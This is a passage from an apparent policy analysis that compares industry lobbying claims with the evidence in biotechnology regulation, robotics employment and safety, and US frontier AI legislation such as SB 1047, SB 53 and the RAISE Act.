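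The universities did not get the national law they had asked for, and Cambridge kept its own rules. But Kennedy's commission was never created either, and most of the scientists cared mainly about preventing it. Peterson attributes the failure partly to disagreement in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted NIH to stay in charge.

The scientists' later, calmer view of the risk has held up well. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and the National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research had not accidentally caused a new epidemic. Because the safety record continued after the rules had loosened, it is better evidence of low risk than safety under strict rules would be. The precautions also delayed research fairly little. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director of the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that they set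 it back by two or three years at most.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By the early 1980s companies wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors, but it was unclear which agency had to approve the tests. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin had won a court order against a field trial of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost. Firms warned the federal government about the confusion, and in spring 1984 the White House set up a working group.

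The Office of Science and Technology Policy answered the industry's case with its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which made the existing-law frame government policy by having agencies use the statutes they already had. The EPA would review microbial pesticides, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) plants and animal vaccines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) foods and medicines. An early plan had called for a supervisory science board. According to Hoffmann (1989), the committee that replaced it could coordinate the agencies but could not review their decisions. When the White House announced the policy, it stressed that the United States led the world in biotechnology (Reagan Library, 1986).

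The Industrial Biotechnology Association (IBA), which later merged into what is now the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), studied the framework for three months and endorsed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that the IBA asked for clearer definitions, some exemptions and changes to USDA's proposals, and that people close to the process thought these requests were achievable. The association said its members needed clear rules and the public's trust. Rifkin took the endorsement as proof that the industry had written the guidelines. David Kingsbury, who led the working group, denied any direct industry input and said that many scientists found the rules too strict.

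The record does not settle that dispute. Industry complaints came before the working group and the IBA's approval came after its report, which is consistent with influence. But the Reagan administration already disliked new regulation, and many biologists independently believed that the technique posed no special danger. There is better evidence that industry influenced a later White House policy paper. A staff member on the president's competitiveness council told BioWorld that the paper was a response to industry concerns that the rules lacked focus.

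The framework also followed the product principle less closely than its supporters implied. In *Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989), Edward Lee Rogers, a lawyer on a panel with the IBA's president, questioned whether officials could sensibly single out "intergeneric" organisms, which combine genes from different genera. That category depends on how somebody made the organism. USDA reviewed a plant if the developer had used DNA from a plant pest. Most developers had, because the standard tool for inserting genes was a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. A company that shot the same gene into the plant on metal particles, using no pest DNA, could avoid USDA's review.

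The FDA came closer to the principle in 1992, when it decided to judge engineered foods by their composition. It asked companies to consult it before selling a new food but did not require them to. When the White House reviewed the policy in 2015, BIO credited the framework with making its members' products possible.

### Europe's directives and the standstill

In 1990 the European Community passed a new law, a directive on releasing engineered organisms. It covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Every such organism needed a risk assessment and an approval in which national governments had a say. The directive exempted plants bred using radiation or chemicals because those methods had a long record of use, although they cause random mutations.

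The EU approved engineered crops slowly at first, and after October 1998 it approved no new ones. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease. The first American shipments of engineered soybeans arrived in Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones. In June 1999 five member governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing.

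EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, argued that the EU's own scientific committees had already cleared many of the blocked products, that governments were delaying for political reasons, and that research would leave Europe. In public it also emphasized the technology's benefits. In a 1997 paper obtained by Greenpeace, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had advised EuropaBio to avoid arguments about health and environmental risk because the public would not believe companies on these subjects. The firm recommended leaving reassurance to regulators and talking about products that offered hope. The paper does not establish how much of this advice EuropaBio followed.

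Much of what EuropaBio said about the delay was accurate. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium and that this had caused undue delay. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. A 2003 survey by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre found that applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that 39% of the organisations surveyed had cancelled research projects. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012.

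The association was right about the delay but did not get the law it wanted. The standstill ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import, but by then the EU had replaced the 1990 directive with a stricter one and added compulsory labelling. Companies have to label oil from engineered soybeans even when no test can tell it from ordinary oil. A 2015 law let member governments ban growing approved crops without showing a risk, and 17 of the 28 did so across their whole territory. But the EU imports large amounts of engineered soy for animal feed, so EuropaBio's members had more success with imports than with seeds for European farmers.

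### Labels in the United States

American campaigners who had lost the argument over approvals began calling for mandatory labels on genetically engineered foods. The FDA saw no reason to require them, since it did not consider the use of genetic engineering a material fact about a food. Food companies agreed, and added that a compulsory label would look like a warning.

The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) led the opposition. When Washington State voted on labelling in 2013, the GMA collected millions of dollars from members through a special account so that campaign filings would name it instead of them. Toenshoff describes this kind of shielding, but the GMA took it further than the law allowed. Voters narrowly rejected the labelling proposal. The state sued the GMA, and the courts imposed an $18 million penalty.

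Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, to take effect in July 2016. The GMA and other associations sued, and in 2015 a federal judge refused to block the law. The associations then asked Congress to preempt state labelling laws, arguing for uniform national rules, as AI companies later would in opposing state AI laws. They also predicted high costs. A study for the Corn Refiners Association estimated that Vermont's law would cost the average American household $1,050 a year, assuming that manufacturers would replace engineered ingredients throughout the country instead of labelling their products.

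The House passed a bill in 2015 that would have overridden state laws and kept labelling voluntary. The Senate blocked a similar bill in March 2016. With Vermont's deadline approaching, companies including General Mills and Mars announced that they would label their products nationwide, which made the cost forecast hard to believe. In July Congress passed a compromise that overrode state labelling laws, as the associations wanted, but made disclosure compulsory, which they had opposed. Companies could use text, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Courts have since sided with critics on two details. In 2022 a judge found that USDA had wrongly allowed companies to rely on scannable codes when its own study showed that many shoppers could not use them, and in 2025 an appeals court rejected the department's exemption for highly refined foods.

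Vermont's labeling law was in force for less than a month, but that was enough to test the industry's claim that labels would frighten people. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country. After labels appeared, opposition to engineered food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to elsewhere. The result covers one small state over a short period, but it suggests the opposite of what the industry warned.

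### Gene editing reopens the argument

Newer methods, especially CRISPR, let scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot without adding DNA from another species. The result may be identical to a plant that breeding or chance mutation could produce. This strengthened the product argument, because an inspector may be unable to tell which process was used.

USDA's 2020 rule exempted plants with certain single changes that breeders could also have made, and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The judge found that the department had not properly explained why it left out its powers over noxious weeds, which earlier drafts had included, or dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption (Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory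 Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*). He did not find that edited plants were dangerous. At least 99 plants had already received exemptions, which they kept. USDA returned to its older procedures in early 2025 (APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*).

Europe has moved the other way. In 2018 the EU's top court ruled that edited plants fell under the full rules for modified organisms. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The law sorts plants into two groups:

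| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which plants** | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| **What the developer must do** | Show that the plant meets the criteria | Obtain a risk assessment and an approval |
| **Treatment afterwards** | Like a conventional plant | Like other modified organisms |

At the European Parliament's request, the law excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides from the first category (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028 (UK Government, 2026). Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules, according to the European Commission.

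Thirty farming and food organisations welcomed the law after, by their count, more than eight years of negotiation (ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026)). The seed company KWS said the law would help Europe "remain competitive", as AgriBusiness Global's *Seed Industry Applauds EU Approval of New Genomic Techniques Regulation* reported. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of the technology, called the law deregulation for the vast majority of the expected new plants. The industry has won only part of its case. The law does not change the rules for older forms of genetic engineering, and Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, complain that edited animals and microbes have no equivalent route to market.

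### How accurate the industry's claims were

The most thorough check is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee reviewed about 900 studies. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten engineered food for twenty years, and western Europe, where most people had eaten little of it. The committee found no sign that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, although overuse of one weedkiller on crops engineered to tolerate it had led to resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers.

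The committee backed much of the product argument too. It recommended that regulators base their scrutiny of a new plant on how novel its traits are and what harm they might do. But it applied the same test to conventionally bred plants, so a consistent product rule could require more review of some ordinary crops, something seed companies had not asked for.

Krimsky and Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's twenty members had financial ties, such as patents or company research funding, that the report did not disclose. Those ties are a fair reason to check the report's conclusions against other reviews. The European Commission's 2010 summary of its own research had reached a similar view of the risk. Neither review settles whether glyphosate, the weedkiller farmers most often use on tolerant crops, can cause cancer, and a rule that covers only the plant can miss hazards in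 how people farm it.

The promised benefits have a more mixed record. In 1977 drug companies hoped to make insulin with recombinant DNA, and engineered insulin went on sale in 1982. The White House announced in 1986 that companies were working on crops that would resist insects, resist frost or make their own fertiliser. Farmers have grown insect-resistant crops since 1996, and the academies found that these reduced crop losses and insecticide spraying. Thirty years after the announcement, farmers still could not buy the frost-resistant or self-fertilising crops. The academies also found no evidence that engineering had sped up the long rise in American yields of maize, soybeans and cotton. Results elsewhere have been better, especially in poorer countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests. Klümper and Qaim, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*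 (2014), found average yield gains of 22%. Companies blame regulation for the missing products. That is plausible for crops with small markets, but a cereal that makes its own fertiliser is also very hard to build.

### Why a similar case fared so differently

The industry's safety claim was about equally true in the United States and Europe, so its accuracy cannot explain why policymakers in Washington accepted it in 1986 and those in Brussels did not for another forty years.

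Differences in procedure explain much of the difference between American and European outcomes. American officials could apply the product principle under old statutes, and opponents then needed Congress or a court to stop them. In Europe every approval needed support from national governments, so opponents only had to stall, though procedure doesn't explain why those governments wanted to. Procedure also helps explain the industry's defeats in the United States, since Vermont could act without federal permission and a judge could throw out a badly reasoned rule.

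The beef scandal probably explains some of that, since it led Europeans to distrust official assurances just before the soybeans arrived. But it cannot explain the choice to regulate the process, because the directive came six years earlier.

Protectionism, which American trade officials suspected, is not a satisfying explanation for the standstill. It shut out some American maize, but the EU kept importing the engineered soy its livestock farmers needed, and several of the companies held back were European. Lobbying strength is not a satisfying explanation either. The IBA had a sympathetic White House, but EuropaBio made much the same case on behalf of large companies and lost for two decades.

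Another explanation is that people consider who benefits. The first engineered crops helped farmers and seed companies but offered shoppers no visible benefit. Europeans accepted insulin made by genetic engineering with little protest, which suggests that many of them were judging the product rather than the process, though not only on safety. The 2026 law fits this explanation fairly well. Its supporters promised crops that would survive drought and need less spraying, and Parliament did not extend the lighter rules to the weedkiller-tolerant plants that had started the dispute.

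## Robotics: claims about jobs and safety compared with labour-market data

Robots, like engineered crops, can benefit some people at the expense of others. A factory owner who buys a welding robot may save money while a welder loses a job. Robot makers have therefore had to talk a lot about employment, and economists have since collected enough data to check much of what the robot makers said.

Two trade associations have led the industry's side of the debate. The Robotic Industries Association (RIA) represented the industry in the United States from 1974 until it merged into the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) in 2021. A3 has more than 1,400 member organisations, including companies that make, install and use robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), based in Frankfurt, has national associations, companies and research institutes as members. It publishes the standard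 annual count of the world's robots, so even economists who dispute its claims about jobs depend on its data.

### From job creation to competition with China

In 2010 Jeff Burnstein, president of the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), argued in a BusinessWeek column that robots help create jobs, according to the association's *RIA President Writes Guest Column on Robots & Job Creation* (2010). The International Federation of Robotics commissioned Gorle and Clive's *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (2011) from Metra Martech, a London consultancy. According to the announcement in RoboticsTomorrow, *Robots to Create More Than a Million Jobs by 2016* (2011), one million robots had directly created close to three million jobs.

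Robohub's *Do industrial robots really have a positive impact on employment?* (2013) explains how the consultants reached such figures. For electronics, for example, they made "broad estimates" of how many jobs would disappear without the robots because a product became unviable or its production moved to a low-wage country. They had no data on how many workers the robots had displaced, so the result is closer to a count of jobs that depend on robots than to a net gain. A 2013 update credited the robots in use by 2011 with four to six million direct jobs, as BioSpace's *Robots “Will Create 2 Million Jobs in Eight Years”* reported, although the number of robots had grown only slightly.

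The Association for Advancing Automation (2015) made the simpler argument that robot shipments and US employment had both risen in 1996–2000, 2002–2007 and 2010–2014. These periods leave out the recessions. Companies buy robots and hire people when business is good, so the two would tend to rise together even if every robot displaced a worker. Factories also lost more than a million jobs between 2002 and 2007, even though total employment rose. In 2026, Burnstein was still showing Congress a chart of robot shipments against unemployment.

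By April 2026 Burnstein was putting more weight on a shortage of workers, which changes the argument because a robot that fills a vacancy takes nobody's job. In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* (Burnstein, 2026), delivered on 21 April, he told a House panel that 438,000 manufacturing jobs were vacant and that the number could reach 1.9 million by 2033. The forecast comes from the consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an affiliate of the National Association of Manufacturers. In 2015 the same two organisations predicted that two million manufacturing jobs would go unfilled over the next decade. The 438,000 vacancies do not suggest a shortage on that scale, although a ten-year total is not directly comparable with a count on one day.

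Burnstein's other main theme was China, which installs nearly ten times as many robots a year as the United States. He told the panel that no country can win the AI race without also leading in robotics. His association had earlier made a similar argument about Japan. In *The Year Ahead in Robotics* (Burnstein, 2026), he recalls that it warned US leaders they would lose the industry to that country, and that they did not listen. The warning was accurate. He also believes that fear of job losses kept the government from helping, and on that view the fear itself is a threat to the country.

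AI lobbyists have used the rivalry frame to oppose regulation, but A3 uses it mainly to ask for government support. A3 does not want protection from every foreign competitor. It has warned against tariffs on robots from Japan, Germany and South Korea, because the tariffs would make those robots more expensive for American factories.

### Risks named and left out

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) sent Congress its national robotics strategy on 26 March 2025. *A3 Releases Vision for a U.S. National Robotics Strategy* lists six requests: a federal robotics office, tax incentives, more robots in government, training, research funding and new standards. *A3 Policy Recommendations and Advocacy Principles for the U.S.* contains the fuller text and A3's general principles. In June 2026, A3, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) and associations from Germany and Spain signed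 the IFR's *Barcelona Declaration on Robotics and Automation 2026*, a similar list of ten priorities.

Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, appeared at the same hearing as Burnstein. Her *Written Testimony Submitted to the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* (Helper, 2026) covers some of what the associations omit.

| | Risks named | Risks left out |
|---|---|---|
| **A3's strategy, March 2025** | Losing the lead in robotics and AI; too few trained workers; outdated safety standards | Layoffs, lower wages, losses in particular regions |
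| **Burnstein, April 2026** | Falling behind China; unfilled jobs; public fear of job losses; tariffs | Any estimate of how many workers robots displace, or where |
| **Barcelona Declaration, June 2026** | Ageing populations; labour shortages; conflicting regional standards; lack of capital | Displacement of workers |
| **Helper, April 2026** | Worse jobs; gains that never reach workers; injuries; dependence on foreign robots | Any estimate of local job losses |

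A3's principles dismiss the idea that robots simply eliminate jobs wholesale as a "persistent myth". Economists who find job losses do not claim this either, so it is an easy version of the worry to reject. The principles also state that robotics jobs pay about 30% more than entry-level factory jobs without robots. That may be true, but the workers who lose jobs to robots are not necessarily the ones who get the better-paid jobs.

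The Barcelona Declaration asks governments to "back the evidence" that automation creates more valuable jobs. This resembles Burson-Marsteller's private advice to EuropaBio to leave reassurance to regulators, but the robotics associations made their request publicly.

Like Burnstein, Helper thought mass job loss unlikely, supported a national robotics commission and worried about China. But she called the hiring problem "a wage shortage as much as a skills shortage", noting that a quarter of production workers earned less than $18 an hour in 2024, the starting wage at Walmart. She also told the panel that British wages stagnated for about fifty years during the Industrial Revolution while output rose sharply. She wanted companies that receive public money to provide good jobs in return, a condition that A3's six requests did not include.

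### The labour-market evidence

The best-known evidence against the jobs claim is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compares 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A simple comparison of places with many and few robots would mislead, because a thriving factory might buy robots to expand and a struggling one might buy them to survive. The two economists instead calculated how exposed each area was, given the industries it already had. In simplified form:

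*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)*

If a fifth of a town's workers make cars, carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, and no other local industry adds any, the town's exposure is four robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot growth in European countries that had automated earlier, so that events particular to American factories would not distort the measure.

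One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77%, relative to other areas. The employment effect equals about six jobs lost per robot. Areas more exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, and leaving out Detroit did not change the result. The estimates still depend on the assumption that no other shock hit the same industries at the same time, though controlling for Chinese imports and other likely shocks made little difference.

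Nationally, they estimated a smaller loss of 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and a 0.42% fall in wages. This estimate is less certain because it depends on assumptions, including that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

The International Federation of Robotics replied in 2020 that these findings contradicted recent experience. Employment in the US car industry, the biggest user of robots, had grown by 22% between 2013 and 2018. But this figure covers different years from the findings, and much of the growth was recovery from the financial crisis. The figure also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened with fewer robots.

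An industry can gain jobs in the same years that a region loses them. A company that automates can cut its prices, win customers and hire, while a competitor in another state loses those customers and lays people off. Even if the industry grows overall, its new plants may be far from the old ones. Laid-off workers then spend less in local shops and restaurants, which cut jobs too. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about two-thirds of the fall in local demand for labour to such businesses. Buyers across the country benefit from cheaper cars, which is one reason the national loss is smaller than the local one.

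In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo report that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 took on workers, but that their competitors lost so many that employment in the industry fell. Trade associations often cite studies of companies that adopted robots, and these studies can be accurate but still miss the jobs lost elsewhere.

Graetz and Michaels reached a more favourable result in *Robots at Work* (2018). They compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, predicting where robots would spread from the tasks in each industry that robots could take over. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and did not significantly reduce total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. The IFR reasonably calls the study the key reference on productivity, but its finding of no significant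 job loss does not show that robots create jobs.

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States but has fared better. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner used a similar measure of exposure for German districts between 1994 and 2014, and records that followed individual workers. According to an earlier version of the study, each robot eliminated roughly two manufacturing jobs. New service jobs in the same districts made up for these losses. Most workers already in the factories stayed employed, often by taking on new tasks at the same plant. The losses fell mainly on young people entering the labour market, because factories hired fewer of them. The contrast with the United States suggests that the effect of robots on jobs also depends on training, labour relations and the strength of local service industries.

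Newer studies have not settled how robots affect jobs and wages. Chung and Lee (2023) studied US local labour markets between 2005 and 2016 and found that robots' effect on employment was negative at first but later turned positive. A 2025 meta-analysis by Jurkat, Klump and Schneider found an average effect on wages close to zero, which supports the IFR's claim that robots have not lowered wages overall.

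The International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026), published in August, is more candid than the associations' earlier material. It accepts that robots displace some workers and that findings for the United States are mixed, although its references omit *Robots and Jobs*. Its most striking number is much weaker. It claims that automation brought the EU a net gain of more than 10 million jobs between 1999 and 2010, and cites a 2016 working paper, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn's *Racing with or against the machine?* (2016), with one of the authors' names wrong. The paper covers all technology that replaces routine work, including office computers, so it cannot show what robots did. The federation was also using an old version. In the 2019 version of *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory and colleagues estimated a net gain of 1.8 million jobs:

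- Machines replacing people cost 1.6 million jobs.
- Lower prices increased demand for the affected industries' products, which brought back 1.4 million.
- Higher incomes created 2.0 million jobs in local services.

The gains also depended on owners' income feeding back into local spending. Without this, the effect on demand for labour would have been only half as large.

The IFR also cites a World Economic Forum forecast of 78 million more jobs worldwide by 2030. That total combines the effects of many trends, including ageing populations and green investment. In the same forecast, robots and autonomous systems remove five million more jobs than they create.

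The evidence suggests that companies often hire after buying robots, and that some national economies have absorbed the job losses but many American communities did not. These studies are weak evidence about the humanoid robots that A3 now promotes, because the data come from earlier machines, mostly fixed to factory floors. The IFR is therefore too confident when it states that there is "no reason to believe" AI will change the effect on employment.

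### Safety

Robots can also injure the people who work beside them. In 1979 a robot's arm killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan, probably the first such death. Researchers at NIOSH later counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year.

The industry wrote the main American safety standard, R15.06, which RIA published in 1986. A3 now manages it through a committee of robot makers, installers, users and safety specialists. The current edition, from 2025, follows the international standard ISO 10218. It requires companies to assess the risks of each installation and reduce them, for example with fences, sensors that stop the robot when someone approaches, or limits on speed and force.

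Compliance with the R15.06 safety standard is voluntary, and OSHA has no workplace rule specifically for robots. Its inspectors rely on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. They can cite R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, which gives the standard some legal force. The low number of deaths is encouraging, but it does not show how much the standard itself contributed, because many of these robots worked behind fences.

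Burnstein conceded in his testimony that the older standards do not necessarily work well for AI-powered robots that walk or work close to people. That month he also wrote that humanoid robots had no safety standards yet. He proposed that government convene "industry self-governance efforts", which fits the self-regulation frame. Helper wanted Congress to fund OSHA, NIOSH and NIST, the federal standards institute, to develop standards and guidance themselves.

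The claim that robots take over dangerous work has good support. Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang (2022) found fewer workplace injuries in American areas with more exposure to robots. They also found more deaths from drugs and alcohol in those areas, but no comparable harm to mental health in Germany. Factory injury counts would not include any harm to people who no longer work there.

The EU has gone further than the United States. Its new machinery regulation, which covers safety and protection against tampering with software, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Most robot makers will still be able to certify their own products, usually by following standards that industry experts helped write, but an outside body must check safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required outside checks for a longer list of machines. Manufacturers'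 associations objected, and the final law lets makers of most of those machines certify their own products if they follow the standards.

### Taxing robots

If robots displace workers, a government could tax the robots to slow the change or to pay for retraining. A3's principles call this "a tax on productivity", and the Barcelona Declaration asks governments never to penalise automation.

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robotics law that raised the possibility that governments would need to tax companies' use of robots if employment fell. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted the report by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but rejected the passages on a robot tax. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) welcomed the result. A different vote would not have created a tax, because the Parliament was only asking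 the Commission for proposals, and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member government.

The idea of taxing robots has survived. South Korea moved in that direction in 2017 by reducing a tax break for companies that automate, and the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax in October 2025. Economists who support one generally want it to be small. Costinot and Werning, for example, calculated an ideal rate of between 1% and 3.7%.

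A3 is right that such a tax would discourage some productive investment. But existing taxes already affect the choice between a worker and a machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and equipment and software at about 5%. A3 wants Congress to add tax credits for automation, which would widen that gap. Helper told the subcommittee that a special tax break for robots would complicate the tax system, and that the money might do more good if spent on advice for small manufacturers.

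## Frontier AI in the United States: from voluntary commitments to the fight over state laws

The robotics associations mostly asked Washington for support, but the leading developers of frontier AI began by asking for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outsiders, and to guard trained models against theft. They also promised to publish their systems' limitations and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments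 carried no penalties, and companies have kept them unevenly.

President Biden went further that October with an executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, complained that this red tape would keep new competitors out of the market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had still not passed a general AI law, and by then the main fight had moved to the states.

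### Who speaks for the industry

Individual companies made the 2023 commitments, but associations have done much of the arguing since. The US Chamber of Commerce has members in every industry, most of which use AI but don't build it. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. TechNet is a network of technology executives, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents makers of hardware and software. The *State Legislation* page of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) describes the association's members as a broad cross section of communications and technology firms. NetChoice often sues states over their internet laws. Chamber of Progress calls itself centre-left. It only partly fits the definition of a trade association because, by its own account, the companies that fund it have no vote on its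 positions.

Anthropic and OpenAI join associations too. Both belong to the Data Center Coalition, for example, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. But each also lobbies in its own name, and they have disagreed with each other and with the associations.

### Is the catastrophe frame a diversion?

Some critics regard the warnings about extinction as lobbying. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. On this account, AI executives talk about future disasters to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and to make their companies seem the only ones able to control what they have built. Kayser-Bril notes that the executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not pause. That September, the president of the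 European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the American companies' voluntary rules.

Others think the frame favours incumbents. A licence that costs millions of dollars would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large companies of exaggerating the danger for this reason, the kind of behaviour Stigler's theory predicts.

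But many people who do not work for these companies share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the extinction statement, along with hundreds of other researchers. Tanglis and O'Grady quote Hinton's warning that AI will make a few people much richer and most people poorer, so worrying about extinction does not seem to have stopped him from worrying about inequality. Kayser-Bril has no private letters or minutes like those from the vinyl chloride case, and doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan.

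Some evidence counts against the claim that the frame diverts attention from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants warnings about existential risk. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not focus on legislators, but American states have passed far more laws on matters such as deepfakes, privacy and automated hiring than on catastrophic risk.

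The state laws that eventually passed apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and leave start-ups alone. Incumbents may still have had that motive and hoped for a different law, but so far the frame has not produced the barrier that Ng feared.

Most of the associations rarely use the catastrophe frame, which suggests that it isn't the industry's main lobbying strategy. They talk about innovation, conflicting state laws and China. A more plausible version of the charge is that some companies get credit for taking the danger seriously while associations they help to fund oppose the rules. Toenshoff found a similar division of labour on climate. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone at an AI company planned this.

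### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that framed AI risk as potential catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that failed to meet these requirements.

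TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and that the state should punish harmful uses instead. They also said the bill's shutdown requirement would lead companies to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, because nobody can shut down other people's copies. Wiener responded by limiting the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The objection about customers was harder to answer, since no one could reliably predict or prevent every dangerous use.

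OpenAI, whose chief executive had proposed licensing a year earlier, also opposed the bill. It wrote that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had made the same warning about extinction as OpenAI, first asked for changes. After legislators made many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

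Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The associations got the result they wanted, but he accepted only some of their reasoning. He agreed that the bill paid too little attention to how people would use a model. But he objected that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for covering more developers, and he wrote that California might well have to act without Congress. Because the bill never became law, the prediction that engineers would leave was not tested.

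### Three state laws

A group of experts appointed by Newsom recommended more disclosure and better protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely followed this advice. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audits.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Chamber of Progress lobbied against it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

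New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, that June. Industry groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or soften it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to much smaller fines and to wording closer to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. By the time Hochul signed, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, though each still wanted a federal one.

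Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Opponents in California and New York had failed to stop legislation, but the final laws required much less than the original proposals, and California had dropped the audits that Illinois later adopted.

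An association can use a law that is in force, or about to be, to argue against the next one. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, gave the US Chamber's response to ten bills before the New York City Council. The Chamber said the council should consider whether it needed the bills at all, given that the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act. This existing-law frame does not fit well here, because the RAISE Act deals with catastrophic risks from a few very large developers, while several of the city's bills dealt with ordinary chatbots and advertisements. The Chamber had a better point about drafting when it said that some definitions were broad enough to include routine office software, and that businesses would have to comply with standards nobody had written yet.

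### Attempts to override the states

The uniformity frame is based on a real increase in state activity. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to a CCIA count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Using the association's own assumptions, CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035.

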